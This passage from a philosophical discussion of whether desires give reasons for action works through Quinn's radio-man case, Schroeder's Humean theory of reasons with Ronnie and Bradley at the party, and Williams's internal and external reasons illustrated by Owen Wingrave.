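3. The radio man is in such a state, and he has no other aim that turning on radios would serve.
4. So if he asks himself what there is to be said for turning on a radio, he can answer only that he is set up to do it.
5. Being set up to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it.
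6. So the state doesn't make turning on the radio sensible, even to him.
7. So if desires do give us reasons, they don't do so merely by disposing us to act.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which Smithies and Weiss support with the general principle that you have a reason to do something only if you could rationally conclude, just by reflecting, that you have one. They mean only reasons that bear on what it is rational to do given the information you have. Ines's brother, who is about to enjoy his coffee but doesn't expect to, has a reason only in the other sense, as something a fully informed adviser would point out to him. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening to anything, doesn't enjoy turning on radios and isn't helping anyone. He may not even find his disposition to turn them on, since he would have to learn about it by watching what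 he does.

Smithies and Weiss compare the man who turns on radios with a character invented by Ned Block, a man who is blind in part of his visual field but keeps forming correct beliefs about what is there. Block's character doesn't experience seeing these things and has no evidence that his hunches are reliable. Intuitively, he has no reason to believe them.

But suppose the radio man has kept a diary for years and knows all about his disposition. He is no better able to justify himself, because knowing that you tend to do something isn't the same as knowing something in its favour. So the principle about reflection seems to add little to the fifth step, which we must find plausible anyway. And anyone who allows, as Velleman does, that desires may give people reasons they are unaware of will reject the principle.

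### What the disposition explains

Quinn accepts that the man's state may help to explain causally why he turns on a particular radio. If we know about his state, we can predict that he will turn on the radio in the dentist's waiting room and ignore one that is already playing. A host who knows about it may have good reason to hide the kitchen radio. Davidson's schema fits him as well as it fits the person who eats light bulbs.

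His behaviour is unlike a twitch because his beliefs and other desires guide it. Smithies and Weiss assume that he will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but will stay out if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. So we can explain his behaviour in some detail and still have no idea what he sees in it, if he sees anything.

In *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* (2008), Alvarez argues that a person who does something simply because he feels like it doesn't do it for a reason, although there is a reason why he does it. If that is right, the radio man has an explanatory reason but no motivating reason. If Quinn is also right, the man has no normative reason either.

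We could change the radio case to resemble one of Alvarez's examples. At a lecture, you notice a loose thread on the jacket of the stranger in front of you. You decide to leave it alone, but you want to remove it so badly that you can't follow the lecture, and eventually you pick it off. Alvarez thinks your reason is that removing the thread will let you concentrate, not the mere fact that you wanted to remove it.

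Suppose silent radios distract the man so much that he can't follow a conversation. He then has a good reason to turn them on, and anyone can recognise it. But it is a reason to get rid of a distraction, and a pill that removed the urge would do just as well. Most urges we know are uncomfortable to resist, so we can easily read that discomfort into Quinn's story without noticing. Someone who feels that the man must have some reason to turn on the radios may be doing this.

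### Does he really want to?

A subjectivist can accept Quinn's verdict and explain it by saying that the man has no desire to turn on radios. Quinn leaves room for this reply, since he says he is "not at all sure" whether the state is a basic desire, one that doesn't rest on any further aim. But the subjectivist then has to say what the man lacks, and we can test each answer by imagining that he has what was missing.

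One way to distinguish a desire from an urge is by pleasure. Michael Smith observes that people who are disposed to make things a certain way generally like it when things are that way, and the radio man doesn't. *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* (2014), a post on the blog The Space of Reasons, similarly proposes that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and to be so disposed because the thought of having it pleases you and the thought of not having it displeases you. On this definition, if the thought of radios playing doesn't please the man, he has only an urge, and in that case he is not a counterexample to subjectivism. If the thought does please him, he has a desire, but it is no longer obvious that he lacks a reason.

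If the man enjoys turning on radios, he does seem to have a reason to do it, but an opponent of subjectivism can say that this reason comes entirely from the pleasure, not his disposition. A woman who has never felt inclined to turn on a radio, but would enjoy it if she tried, seems to have as much reason to turn one on as he does.

The same post also notes that Ulrike Heuer used Quinn's case against the view that all reasons for action are based on desires, but that this view doesn't imply that all desires give reasons. Similarly, the fact that all wine comes from grapes doesn't imply that all grapes become wine. So a subjectivist could admit that the radio man has a desire and still deny that he has a reason. She would then have to say which desires do give reasons, and it would be awkward for her to answer that only desires for things worth wanting do.

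Another answer appeals to attention. Mark Schroeder connects desire with what strikes a person as salient, but Smithies and Weiss object that the thought of a radio upstairs could grab the man's attention and make him go up there even if he felt nothing positive about it.

In *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, Copp and Sobel (2002) complain that Quinn tells us too little about the man. Perhaps his arm shoots out and turns the knob whenever he passes a radio. In that case he no more wants to turn on radios than we want to blink. Wanting something normally involves more, such as thinking about it, planning how to get it and objecting when somebody gets in the way. If the man does all this, Copp and Sobel see no reason to deny that he wants to turn on radios, just as a baby wants its mother to cuddle it. He may insist that he has no desire to turn them on, but ex-smokers say the same about cigarettes,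 meaning that they don't endorse the craving.

They are probably right that the man could count as wanting to turn on radios, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to. Suppose he plans a route around the town's electrical shops and sets his alarm so as to arrive when they open, but feels nothing about any of it. He is better organised, but he still can't say anything in favour of what he is doing. The case looks different if he is furious to find one of the shops shut, but then we have given him a feeling about radios as well as a plan.

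### Felt attraction

According to Smithies and Weiss, the man lacks a reason because he has no feeling of this kind. In their account, feelings of attraction and aversion are experiences that present things in a positive or negative way. They distinguish attraction from compulsion, since a person with an irresistible urge to vomit feels that it is about to happen but doesn't feel positively about it. A man who felt attracted to turning on a radio could reason as follows:

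1. I feel attracted to turning on this radio.
2. If I feel attracted to doing something, I have a reason to do it.
3. So I have a reason to turn on this radio.

He could know the first premise by introspection, and Smithies and Weiss think he could know the second just by thinking about it. Quinn's radio man can't make this argument, because he has no feeling to report.

A feeling can give you a reason even when you don't currently feel it. If the taste of tomatoes revolts you whenever you think about it, you have a reason to avoid them at the salad bar even while you are deep in conversation. Only attraction to a thing for its own sake gives you a new reason. If you feel drawn to turning on the radio only because you hate silence, your reason comes from that hatred.

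Attraction also differs from enjoyment. Someone may long for retirement and then find it dull, or dread a cocktail party and then enjoy it. Smithies and Weiss hold that our reasons depend on attraction rather than enjoyment, because we can discover by reflection what attracts us now but not what we will enjoy later.

Quinn thinks a disposition can make an action sensible only if the agent thinks the action will lead to something good or away from something bad, and the man lacks this thought. We can test this by supposing that he does believe, irrationally, that there is value in turning on radios. Smithies and Weiss say that an irrational belief can't give him a reason, which seems right. He is then much like Yao's man who regards a saucer of mud as good in itself. Smithies and Weiss add that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about value.

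They also argue that all basic desires give reasons that need no further support, and that only feelings of attraction and aversion, or dispositions to have them, can do this. They conclude that every basic desire is such a feeling or disposition, so the radio man has no basic desire to turn on radios. Someone who thinks that desires are simply whatever moves us will reject the first premise and say that he has a desire that gives him no reason. Quinn's uncertainty is compatible with both views.

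Reversing the case gives Smithies and Weiss some support. If a man longed for every radio to be on but always found himself turning them off, we would naturally say that he wanted them on and that something had gone wrong with his behaviour.

Smithies and Weiss's view is harder to accept when people know that their feelings are misleading. They say that feeling positively about doing something gives you a reason to believe that there is some value in doing it, just as seeing your hands gives you a reason to believe that you have hands. But we stop trusting an experience when we learn that it is an illusion. Suppose the man knows that radios attract him only because of a small brain lesion, which could just as easily have made him love umbrellas. Smithies and Weiss allow that new information can undercut a reason as well as outweigh it, so they could say that he no longer has one. But then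 the feeling seems to have mattered mainly as a sign of something good in turning on radios.

They could also insist that he still has a reason. They take a similar line about Davidson's can of paint, saying that a felt yen to drink it is a real reason to do so, though the prospect of being sick heavily outweighs it. Against this, they quote Jonathan Dancy, who says that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly.

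### Seeing something as a reason

T. M. Scanlon agrees with Quinn that the man lacks something like a thought, and he builds this into his account of desire. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says that a person desires something "in the directed-attention sense" if his attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. For example, a man eagerly looks at computer advertisements, and the features of the new models strike him as reasons to buy one, though he needn't believe they are good reasons. Similarly, an ex-smoker may be sure that there is no good reason to have a cigarette and still have the sense that there is one. Scanlon thinks we find the radio man so bizarre because he sees nothing good about a radio's being on.

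Smithies and Weiss think that basic desires give us reasons. In *Précis of What We Owe to Each Other* (2003), Scanlon says that desires almost never do. He thinks that to desire something is to see other considerations as reasons for it, and that any justification for pursuing it comes from those considerations. A thirsty woman's reason for drinking is the pleasure of relieving her thirst, and her desire for a drink doesn't give her a second reason. Scanlon accepts that a person's reasons may depend on facts about that person, as this one depends on the woman being thirsty.

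Copp and Sobel try adding what Scanlon says is missing. The man now keeps thinking how nice it would be if all the radios were on, and whenever it is quiet he finds himself treating the silence as a reason to turn one on. They think he might still have no desire to do so, only two symptoms of an obsession. He may not believe that having the radios on would be pleasant, and the cause may be a brain tumour. Scanlon could reply, borrowing from what Copp and Sobel say about ex-smokers, that perhaps the man does want to turn on the radios and merely wishes that he didn't.

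Their more serious objection is that a baby wants its mother to cuddle it, and a cat can want things, although neither has the concept of a reason. Velleman objected to the guise of the good in much the same way. Scanlon replies that mere urges don't fit well with what we ordinarily mean by "desire", but it would be strange to say that a crying baby doesn't want its mother.

Scanlon also holds that a state can motivate an action only if it involves seeing something as a reason. Copp and Sobel infer that, on Scanlon's view, the radio man doesn't turn on radios intentionally. This is hard to believe, since he looks for radios and avoids the ones he thinks will explode.

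### Could any desire be enough?

Quinn, Scanlon, and Smithies and Weiss all think a reason to act requires more than a disposition. In *Justifying Desires*, Kriegel (2013) defends the view that any desire gives a person some reason to act on it unless something disqualifies it. He models this on Gilbert Harman's view that people are justified in believing what they already believe until they have a special reason to stop. Kriegel says that if you feel like scratching your ear, that alone makes scratching reasonable, as long as nothing counts more heavily against it. He calls his discussion "mostly exploratory" and admits that he has limited confidence in the view.

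His main argument is that if desires had to pass a test before they could justify anything, the result would be moral scepticism, because we could never show that we are justified in wanting not to commit genocide. Since we obviously are justified, he concludes that there is no such test. But his opponents can reply that the victims' suffering justifies this desire, and that it would be a reason not to kill them even if nobody cared.

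Evil desires are an obvious problem for Kriegel. Jean Kambanda, the prime minister of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, wanted to incite the killing, and it seems outrageous to say that this desire gave him any reason to do it. Kriegel replies that the reason may have been so small that we can't intuitively distinguish it from no reason, or that the evil of the desire may have cancelled it completely.

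The radio man's state does not seem to give him even a reason too small for us to notice. Suppose he is standing next to a silent radio with nothing else to do, and turning it on would take no effort, cost no money and disturb no one. Nothing would then outweigh even a tiny reason to turn it on. If his state gave him such a reason, he would make a small mistake by leaving the radio off, and it is hard to see what that mistake would be.

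Kriegel doesn't discuss the radio man, and his view may not apply to this case. He says that desires and similar states all move us to act, but also that they arguably present their objects as good, which the radio man's state doesn't do. People who scratch their ears, as in Kriegel's example, usually have an itch and expect some relief. Without an itch or any expectation of relief, a man whose hand just keeps going up to his ear seems to scratch as pointlessly as the radio man turns on radios.

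### A man who feels drawn to radios

Now suppose the man does feel drawn to radios. When he sees one that is off, turning it on appeals to him for its own sake, and he still doesn't care whether he hears anything. Smithies and Weiss say he has a reason to turn it on, even if he won't enjoy it and doesn't believe it has any value. He also has a reason on Kriegel's view, since this is clearly a desire. On the blog post's definition, he has a desire only if the thought of the radio playing pleases him, and it may not, because longing can be painful.

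Quinn would want to know whether the man thinks anything good will come of turning on the radio. Scanlon would ask what he sees in it. If the man says he loves the click of the switch and the way the dial lights up, Scanlon can accept that enjoyment as a reason. If he says he likes nothing about radios and just feels drawn to them, Scanlon will say the feeling gives him no reason.

Either way, any reason he has is idiosyncratic in the sense that hardly anyone shares it. Like Ines's reason to drink her coffee, it could still be universal in form without being agent-neutral. If he loves the click and the light, he has an unusual taste, like the woman who salts her coffee. If he can say nothing in favour of turning radios on, he has a brute desire, and only Smithies and Weiss, and Kriegel, would say that it gives him a reason. They could point out that everyone knows what it is like to feel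 drawn to something, but his neighbour may know that feeling and still not understand why this man is drawn to radios.

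## Two guests at a party: can one principle cover different tastes?

In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2007) defends a theory of reasons that starts from an ordinary difference in taste, which he describes again in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010). Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. Both are invited to a party tonight. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but a reason for Bradley to stay away. All we know about the two men is that they differ in what they like, so their reasons must differ because of that or some other psychological difference that goes with it.

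Schroeder proposes that every reason anyone has, including a reason to help a stranger, depends on that person's psychology in the way Ronnie's does. He calls this form of subjectivism the Humean Theory of Reasons. Objectivists, who hold that our reasons come from what is good or worth doing and not from our wanting it, usually agree that Ronnie and Bradley have different reasons but disagree with Schroeder about why.

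### One rule for both guests

It is easy to find a principle that applies to both men. For example, if you like dancing, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for you to go. This is true of Bradley as well as Ronnie, but Bradley doesn't meet the condition. The taste has become one of the circumstances, as Ines's taste for coffee did under Nagel's formula. In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder calls a reason "universalizable" if it follows from a general principle of this kind and "universal" only if everybody has it, so Ronnie's reason is universalizable but not universal.

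Whether this leaves anything idiosyncratic depends on what explains the principle. Schroeder compares the two guests with Al, who has promised to meet Rose for lunch at a diner, and Andy, who has promised to visit his sick mother in hospital. At noon Al has a reason to go to the diner and Andy has a reason to go to the hospital. But both have the same reason to keep their promises, for instance that breaking them is a breach of trust. Their different reasons come from this shared one. Perhaps Ronnie and Bradley likewise share a reason to do what they want, which gives Ronnie a reason to go to the party and Bradley a reason to stay at home.

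Schroeder doubts it. He distinguishes an easy claim from a hard one:

Easy: For every person x and every action a, if x wants to do a, then x has some reason to do a.

Hard: There is one reason that counts, for every person x, in favour of doing what x wants.

The claims differ in the same way as "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother". We need the hard claim to treat Ronnie and Bradley like Al and Andy, but only the easy one is obvious. Schroeder's friend Brett wants to finish a doctorate in philosophy and to become a rock star. His reason to work on his dissertation is that it will enable him to finish the doctorate. His reason to record an album is that no label will sign his band without one. Schroeder can't think of a single fact that favours both, let alone one that also favours Ronnie's going to the party. People often tell him that the hard claim itself is such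 a fact. But that claim is true only if there is already such a reason, so the answer is circular. He admits he hasn't proved that a better answer is impossible.

He thinks that no further reason explains the principle. Having a suitable desire is, on his view, part of what it is to have a reason, just as having three straight sides is part of what it is to be a triangle. The principle is the same for everyone, but no shared reason explains why Ronnie's taste matters. If an objectivist can find a shared reason, Ronnie's taste will matter only in the way that it matters where Al arranged to have lunch.

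### The desire in the background

McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, quotes the definition at the heart of the theory. In slightly different words, a fact R is a reason for a person X to do A if there is some p such that

(a) X desires p, and
(b) R helps to explain why X's doing A would promote p.

Schroeder counts an action as promoting p if it makes p more likely than it would be if X did nothing:

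P(p, if X does A) > P(p, if X does nothing)

For Ronnie, let p be that he dances and let A be going to the party. He desires p, and the fact that there will be dancing helps to explain why going makes it more likely that he will dance. So that fact is a reason for him to go. Bradley wants to be nowhere near dancing, and the same fact helps to explain why staying at home would promote that. So for him it is a reason to stay at home.

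Ronnie's desire appears in condition (a) but is not part of R. Schroeder calls it a background condition, which must hold for the fact to be a reason but is not part of the reason. Similarly, a person must meet various conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not parts of the president. Many philosophers, both subjectivists and objectivists, disagree and say that Ronnie's full reason is that there will be dancing and that he likes to dance.

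Schroeder argues that we ordinarily say Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing, and that a theory should make this literally true if it can. According to a review of *Slaves of the Passions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also argues that when people deliberate well, the things they think about are their reasons. Joe, who wants coffee, thinks "there is coffee at the Mill" and sets off without thinking about his desire.

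The reviewer replies that if Joe reminded himself that he likes coffee, he would waste a little time but wouldn't be deliberating badly. When other people work out what Joe has reason to do, they naturally mention what he likes, because it is less obvious to them. We usually explain a fire by mentioning the spark and not the oxygen, but this doesn't show that the oxygen played a smaller part.

The reviewer seems right that what we bother to think about is a poor guide to what our reasons are. But putting desires in the background also allows people who want quite different things to have the same reason, which Schroeder needs if he is to account for morality. If every reason included a fact about the desires of the person who has it, no two people could have the same reason.

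### Reasons for everyone

Suppose Katie needs help. Most people think that this is a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they care about. Schroeder calls such reasons "agent-neutral", by which he means only that everyone has them. A theory that makes all reasons depend on desires seems to imply that there are no such reasons.

Schroeder answers with the example of Susan, who wants a cup of coffee and also wants to talk about a philosophical idea. The lounge has coffee, and philosophers tend to gather around coffee. So the coffee gives her a reason to go to the lounge in two ways, and it would still be a reason if she lost one of these desires. Schroeder suggests that Katie's need may be a reason in many ways, because helping her would promote almost any desire a person could have. If so, no one would lack the reason just because they lacked a particular desire.

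It is hard to see how helping Katie could promote a desire for, say, new shoes. Schroeder's answer is that an action can promote a desire even if it has very little chance of satisfying it. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, imagines that you want to be home by six and can choose between three roads:

- Timely will get you home by six but is ugly.
- Compromise is pretty and gives you an even chance.
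- Scenic is just as pretty but will certainly make you late.

You have some reason to take Compromise, because it is better than Scenic for getting home on time. This is true even if the chance falls to one in a hundred, because Compromise is still slightly better.

McPherson objects that if promotion is this easy, then every action promotes every desire. He imagines looking for his keys, which are in the kitchen, while falsely believing that Amy has them. If he also falsely believes that Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find them. So if we have reason to believe every truth because it might one day help us get what we want, we seem to have the same kind of reason to believe falsehoods. Trying to drive off a cliff also has a minute chance of getting you home by six. McPherson concedes that this doesn't refute Schroeder, who also requires that Katie's need explain why helping her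 promotes the desire. But if her need can explain how helping her promotes your desire for shoes, it can probably explain how harming her does too, so the definition doesn't favour kindness over cruelty.

Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, sees a problem with the phrase "doing nothing". If it means sitting still, nobody can ever have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. Evers also points out that many philosophers would reject the theory even if it gave everyone the right moral reasons. They think a man's reason to stop torturing a cat has nothing to do with whether stopping would serve his desires, so showing that it would serve nearly all of his desires doesn't answer their objection.

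### A reason to eat your car

The less a theory requires for someone to have a reason, the more often it implies that people have reasons they don't seem to have. Schroeder illustrates this with two relatives. His cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and sharpening her axe would help. His aunt Margaret wants to recreate a picture from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars, so she needs to build a spacecraft in her backyard. By his definition, Lucille has a reason to sharpen her axe and Margaret has a reason to build her spacecraft, but most people would say that neither does.

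Schroeder accepts that they have these reasons and tries to explain why it sounds wrong to say so. When we tell people they have a reason to do something, we are usually helping them decide, so they assume that the reason is worth considering. They are even more likely to assume this if we don't say what the reason is, because there is some weak reason to do nearly anything, and it would be pointless to tell them only that one exists.

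Schroeder tests this explanation by telling you that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds plainly false. He then says the reason is that your car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and the claim sounds slightly less insane. Finally, he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you shouldn't give it any weight. He expects the same claim to sound more reasonable by this stage. If he is right, we first rejected it because it suggested that the reason mattered.

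This explanation works for Lucille only if her reason to sharpen the axe is very slight, however much she longs to kill people. Most subjectivists can't say this, because they accept what Schroeder calls proportionalism. On this view, a reason has more weight when the desire behind it is stronger and when the action better promotes that desire. If Lucille wants to be an axe-murderer more than anything else, proportionalism implies that she ought to sharpen the axe.

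Schroeder rejects proportionalism. He thinks a reason's weight is roughly the weight we ought to place on it, which depends on further reasons. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt. You have a good reason to believe that he stole it. If you learn that Tom has an identical twin, you have a reason to place less weight on what you saw. If the twins' mother told you this morning that the other twin is in Bangkok, you have a reason to place less weight on the twin's existence. None of this depends on how much you want anything. Schroeder hopes that Lucille's reason is similarly slight because there are good reasons to place little weight on it.

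The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions how much of subjectivism survives. If our desires give us some reason to do almost anything, and don't settle how weighty those reasons are, they are "masters who offer little or no guidance". The reviewer also argues that Schroeder can't give up proportionalism completely. Suppose you already have a 50 per cent chance of getting something you want. By Schroeder's definition, you have a reason to choose an option that raises the chance to 51 per cent, but none to choose an option that lowers it to 49 per cent. So you have more reason to choose the 51 per cent option. If your chance had started at 30 per cent, you would have had a reason to choose either. It would be very odd if you then had more reason to choose the 49 per cent option, since the options haven't changed. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* argues that subjectivists like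 Schroeder should keep proportionalism, because it is intuitive and he offers nothing better.

Proportionalism fits Schroeder's starting case. The more Ronnie loves dancing, the better his reason to go to the party. Schroeder agrees but thinks it is a mistake to generalise this to all reasons.

The car example may also be too favorable to Schroeder, because there are overwhelming reasons against eating a car. The reviewer mentions a man who wants to count blades of grass. If he has a free afternoon, even a very slight reason would mean that he ought to start, as with the radio man who has nothing else to do. Schroeder could reply that if reasons are so common, the man must also have many reasons to do other things. That is true, but those reasons may be slight as well. Schroeder would then have to explain why they outweigh the man's reason to count grass, without appealing to how much he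 wants to count it.

### Is it the enjoyment that counts?

An objectivist can distinguish Ronnie from the man who counts grass by saying that Ronnie will enjoy himself. In *An Essay on the Desire-Based Reasons Model*, Tanyi (2006) defends a view like Scanlon's, that desires transmit the reasons they are based on but add none of their own. On this view, Ronnie's reason to go to the party is that dancing will be fun.

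This gives the objectivist a partial answer to Schroeder, who asked what single fact could favour so many different actions. When people act on their tastes, that fact may be that they will enjoy what they are doing. If everyone has reason to seek enjoyment, then Ronnie and Bradley are like Al and Andy after all. The answer doesn't cover everything Brett wants, since he may find his dissertation unpleasant. In that case the objectivist has to appeal to some other value, such as understanding a difficult subject.

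In "Pain for Objectivists" (2005), David Sobel argues that objectivists can't use enjoyment to explain these different reasons, even in what he calls matters of mere taste, such as a choice between flavours of ice cream. The problem is saying what enjoyment is. Objectivists could say that it is a particular sensation, which Ronnie gets from dancing and Ines gets from coffee, but it is hard to find any sensation that the two experiences share. Even if there were one, some people might have it and not care for it, and they would then seem to have no reason to seek it.

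More plausibly, enjoying an experience means having it and liking it. But then Ronnie's reason depends on his liking something, and a subjectivist can say she claimed this all along.

Derek Parfit replies that liking is not the same as desiring. We like or dislike a sensation while we are having it, we don't do so for reasons, and we can't be mistaken. But we can want things that don't yet exist, and others can criticise us for wanting them. Sobel answers that liking is still a way of favouring something, and that it is more useful to the subjectivist if it isn't a response to value that was already there. In its broadest form, Schroeder's theory requires only that some psychological feature explains Ronnie's reason, and that feature could be a liking instead of a desire.

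But objectivists can accept that Ronnie's liking makes dancing good for him and still ask why he has reason to pursue what he will like. Suppose he is sulking this afternoon and has no wish to enjoy himself tonight, although he would love the party if he went. The objectivist says he has a reason to go. A subjectivist who counts only his present desires has to deny this, unless going would serve another of those desires. She could appeal instead to what he would want if he thought about it calmly. But this may not always help, since Sharon Street's imaginary eccentrics keep their strange attitudes however much they think calmly about them.

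Sobel concludes only that objectivists don't yet have a better account of reasons of taste than subjectivists do. Someone could agree with him about ice cream and still be an objectivist about cruelty. Schroeder is reluctant to divide reasons in this way, because "reason" doesn't seem to be ambiguous. He also thinks we should find out what makes something a reason for a person by looking at reasons that some people have and others lack, as we would study ellipses by comparing them with egg shapes. That is a good argument for starting with Ronnie, but it doesn't show that the reason to help Katie works in the same way, and Schroeder calls his case presumptive.

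### Common values and personal attachments

In *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001), Joseph Raz offers a way to accept personal differences without basing reasons on desires. He holds that values are universal. If skill and grace make one dance good, they would make any other dance good in the same way, and other people could in principle learn to appreciate them. But Raz distinguishes respecting something of value from engaging with it. Bradley has reason to respect dancing, and so not to wreck the party, but he doesn't have to dance. Nobody can engage with everything worthwhile, and he may prefer to spend his evenings playing chess.

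Our attachments to particular people and activities are personal, and Raz thinks they give our lives meaning. If Ronnie has danced for years, dancing may matter to him in a way that chess never will, even though chess is just as good. But Raz thinks an attachment can give life meaning only if its object really has value. Someone who devoted his life to collecting saucers of mud would be making a mistake.

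The strongest objection is that universal values don't seem to explain why we should stay attached to one thing and not another. If I value a friend for her wit and kindness, I should apparently be willing to exchange her for someone just as kind and slightly wittier. Raz can reply that our shared history makes her special to me. Anyone with such a history would have a similar reason, so the reason is still universal in form.

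But if the attachment adds nothing to my reasons, I have no more reason to stay with my friend than to replace her. If it does add something, a subjectivist will ask why it can do so only when its object has value. Raz answers that otherwise people could give themselves a reason to continue with any foolish project just by sticking to it for long enough. That seems to me a good answer, but it applies only to attachments, and not every taste is one. Someone who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla needn't be attached to chocolate, and vanilla may be just as good.

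### Does Bradley have to care?

Suppose Ronnie is due to work tonight and asks Bradley to swap shifts so that he can go to the party. Bradley knows what it is like to enjoy an evening out, so he understands Ronnie's reason. Christine Korsgaard thinks Bradley can't treat that reason as merely Ronnie's concern. Her earlier paper "The Reasons We Can Share" relies on the premise that we owe respect to other people's humanity. *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) argues that reasons are public by their nature, so one person's reason must be able to count as a reason for others.

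Korsgaard models her argument on Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If I alone could understand a word, nothing would separate using it correctly from merely seeming to, so it would have no meaning. She thinks a reason that could only ever have force for one person is similarly impossible, and she points to how people reason together. When a student and a teacher try to arrange a meeting, the student may say that she has a class at two. The teacher treats this as a reason against meeting at two, not just as a fact about her, and they decide together.

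Critics reply that understanding a reason is different from giving it weight. Even if Wittgenstein is right about language, it follows only that Bradley must be able to understand Ronnie's reason, and he does. When two people play chess, each can see why the other has a reason to take a bishop, but neither has a reason to let the other take it. The student and the teacher both want to meet, so each already has their own reason to take account of the other's timetable.

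In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard also argues that we need to share reasons with ourselves over time. If Ronnie buys a ticket today for a dance next month, he relies on his later self to treat today's reasons as having some force. Otherwise he couldn't carry out any plan. She thinks we have to treat other people's reasons in the same way to act together with them. But next month Ronnie will probably still love dancing and will remember why he bought the ticket, whereas Bradley has never loved dancing and may have no plan that involves Ronnie. If Bradley agrees to swap shifts, it may be because Ronnie is a friend or worked a shift for him last month. He could have either reason and still think dancing is a waste of an evening.

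## Owen Wingrave and the army: can there be a reason that nothing in the agent supports?

If Bradley swaps shifts because Ronnie is his friend, his reason connects with something he already cares about. In Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", later made into an opera by Benjamin Britten, Owen's family insist on a reason with no such connection. They tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead elsewhere.

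Bernard Williams discusses the case in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). Owen's family might say that there is a reason for him to join the army. They wouldn't take this back even if we showed them that Owen would never find anything in his own outlook that favoured joining, however long he thought about it, because they never meant their claim to depend on his outlook. Williams asks what they do mean, and he doubts that it can be true.

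### What an internal reason is

He distinguishes two ways of understanding the sentence "Owen has a reason to join the army". On the internal interpretation, it is true only if Owen has some motive that joining would serve. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever his motives are. The family mean it externally, so the reason they have in mind doesn't depend on Owen's desires. It needn't be a moral reason. Kant thought that moral duties bind people whatever they want, but someone could agree with him about morality and still think that having soldiers for ancestors gives Owen no reason to do anything.

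Williams calls everything that can motivate an agent the agent's "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes desires, ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects. None of these has to be selfish. If Owen couldn't bear to disappoint his grandfather, that loyalty would be part of his S and might give him an internal reason to join the army, even though he hates it.

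In a later formulation, Williams says that A has a reason to do X only if

A could conclude that he should do X by following a sound deliberative route from the motivations in his S.

Julia Markovits quotes this formulation in "Internal Reasons and the Motivating Intuition", a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), edited by Michael Brady. She points out that it is slightly misleading because other reasons can outweigh A's reason to do X. It is enough that A would be motivated to some extent to do X if he deliberated rationally.

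A sound route can't rely on a false belief. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, we can explain what he did just as we would if it had been gin, and he is acting rationally given what he believes. Williams still thinks it is more natural to say that the man has no reason to drink it and only believes he has one. He has a motivating reason to drink the petrol, but no normative one. Since he does want to drink what is in the bottle, an internal reason takes more than an actual want.

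People can also have internal reasons they don't know about. If there is gin in the cupboard behind him, the man may well have a reason to open the cupboard.

Deliberation includes much more than finding means to ends. A woman who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one. Someone with two clashing plans may find a way to carry out one after the other, or may have to decide which matters more. Imagination can also change what we want, so Williams doesn't think of S, the agent's set of motivations, as fixed. A boy who longs to be a soldier might lose the wish once he vividly pictures a battle, and another might acquire it by picturing the friendships.

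Williams accepts an awkward consequence about needs. Suppose a man needs medicine but says he has no interest in staying healthy. When we tell him he has a reason to take it, we may be assuming that deep down he must want to be well. But if he really doesn't, isn't mistaken about the facts, and no amount of deliberation would change his mind, then Williams says the man has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that we rarely know all this about anyone.

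### The argument from explanation

Philosophers disagree about how Williams's argument against external reasons is supposed to work, and Stephen Finlay suggests in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that most of them have misunderstood it. The text supports a reading along these lines:

1. If something is a reason to do X, then someone could do X for that reason, and the reason would help to explain the action.
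2. Only something that motivates people can explain what they intentionally do.
3. An external reason is one that can exist when the agent has no motive to act on it. So the mere fact that there is such a reason can't explain anyone's action.
4. The agent's believing that there is such a reason could explain the action. But someone who believes this already has a motive, so we have to ask how a person who lacks the motive could come to have the belief.
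5. A defender of external reasons must say that the person acquires the motive by coming to believe in the reason, and comes to believe in it by considering the matter "aright".
6. To consider the matter aright is to deliberate correctly. So if there is an external reason for A to do X, A would be motivated to do X if he deliberated rationally, whatever his motives were at the start.
7. But deliberation has to start from motives the agent already has. If A could reach the new motive from those, his reason was internal all along. If he couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

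Williams concludes that external reason statements are very probably all false.

Owen might enlist because he has come to see his family's military tradition as a reason to join. But then he has changed in other ways too. He now admires soldiers, say, and would be ashamed to stay at home. He now has an internal reason to join, but this doesn't show that he had any reason before he changed.

Someone might object that rational people are generally disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, so Owen could acquire the motive just by coming to believe that he has a reason to enlist. Williams replies that this doesn't explain what Owen would be believing. If he would be believing that rational deliberation would motivate him to enlist, we still have to explain how that could be true.

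Williams distinguishes explaining an action from justifying it, but he holds that whatever justifies an action must also be able to explain it.

Owen is a convenient example for Williams because few readers think that family pride obliges anyone to become a soldier. The conclusion is harder to accept if we imagine a landlord who lets his tenants freeze and would feel no concern for them however carefully he deliberated. Williams has to say that this landlord has no reason to repair the boiler. Williams can still call the landlord cruel or selfish, and say that things would be a lot better if he were different. But he won't say that the landlord is being irrational or ignoring a reason that he has.

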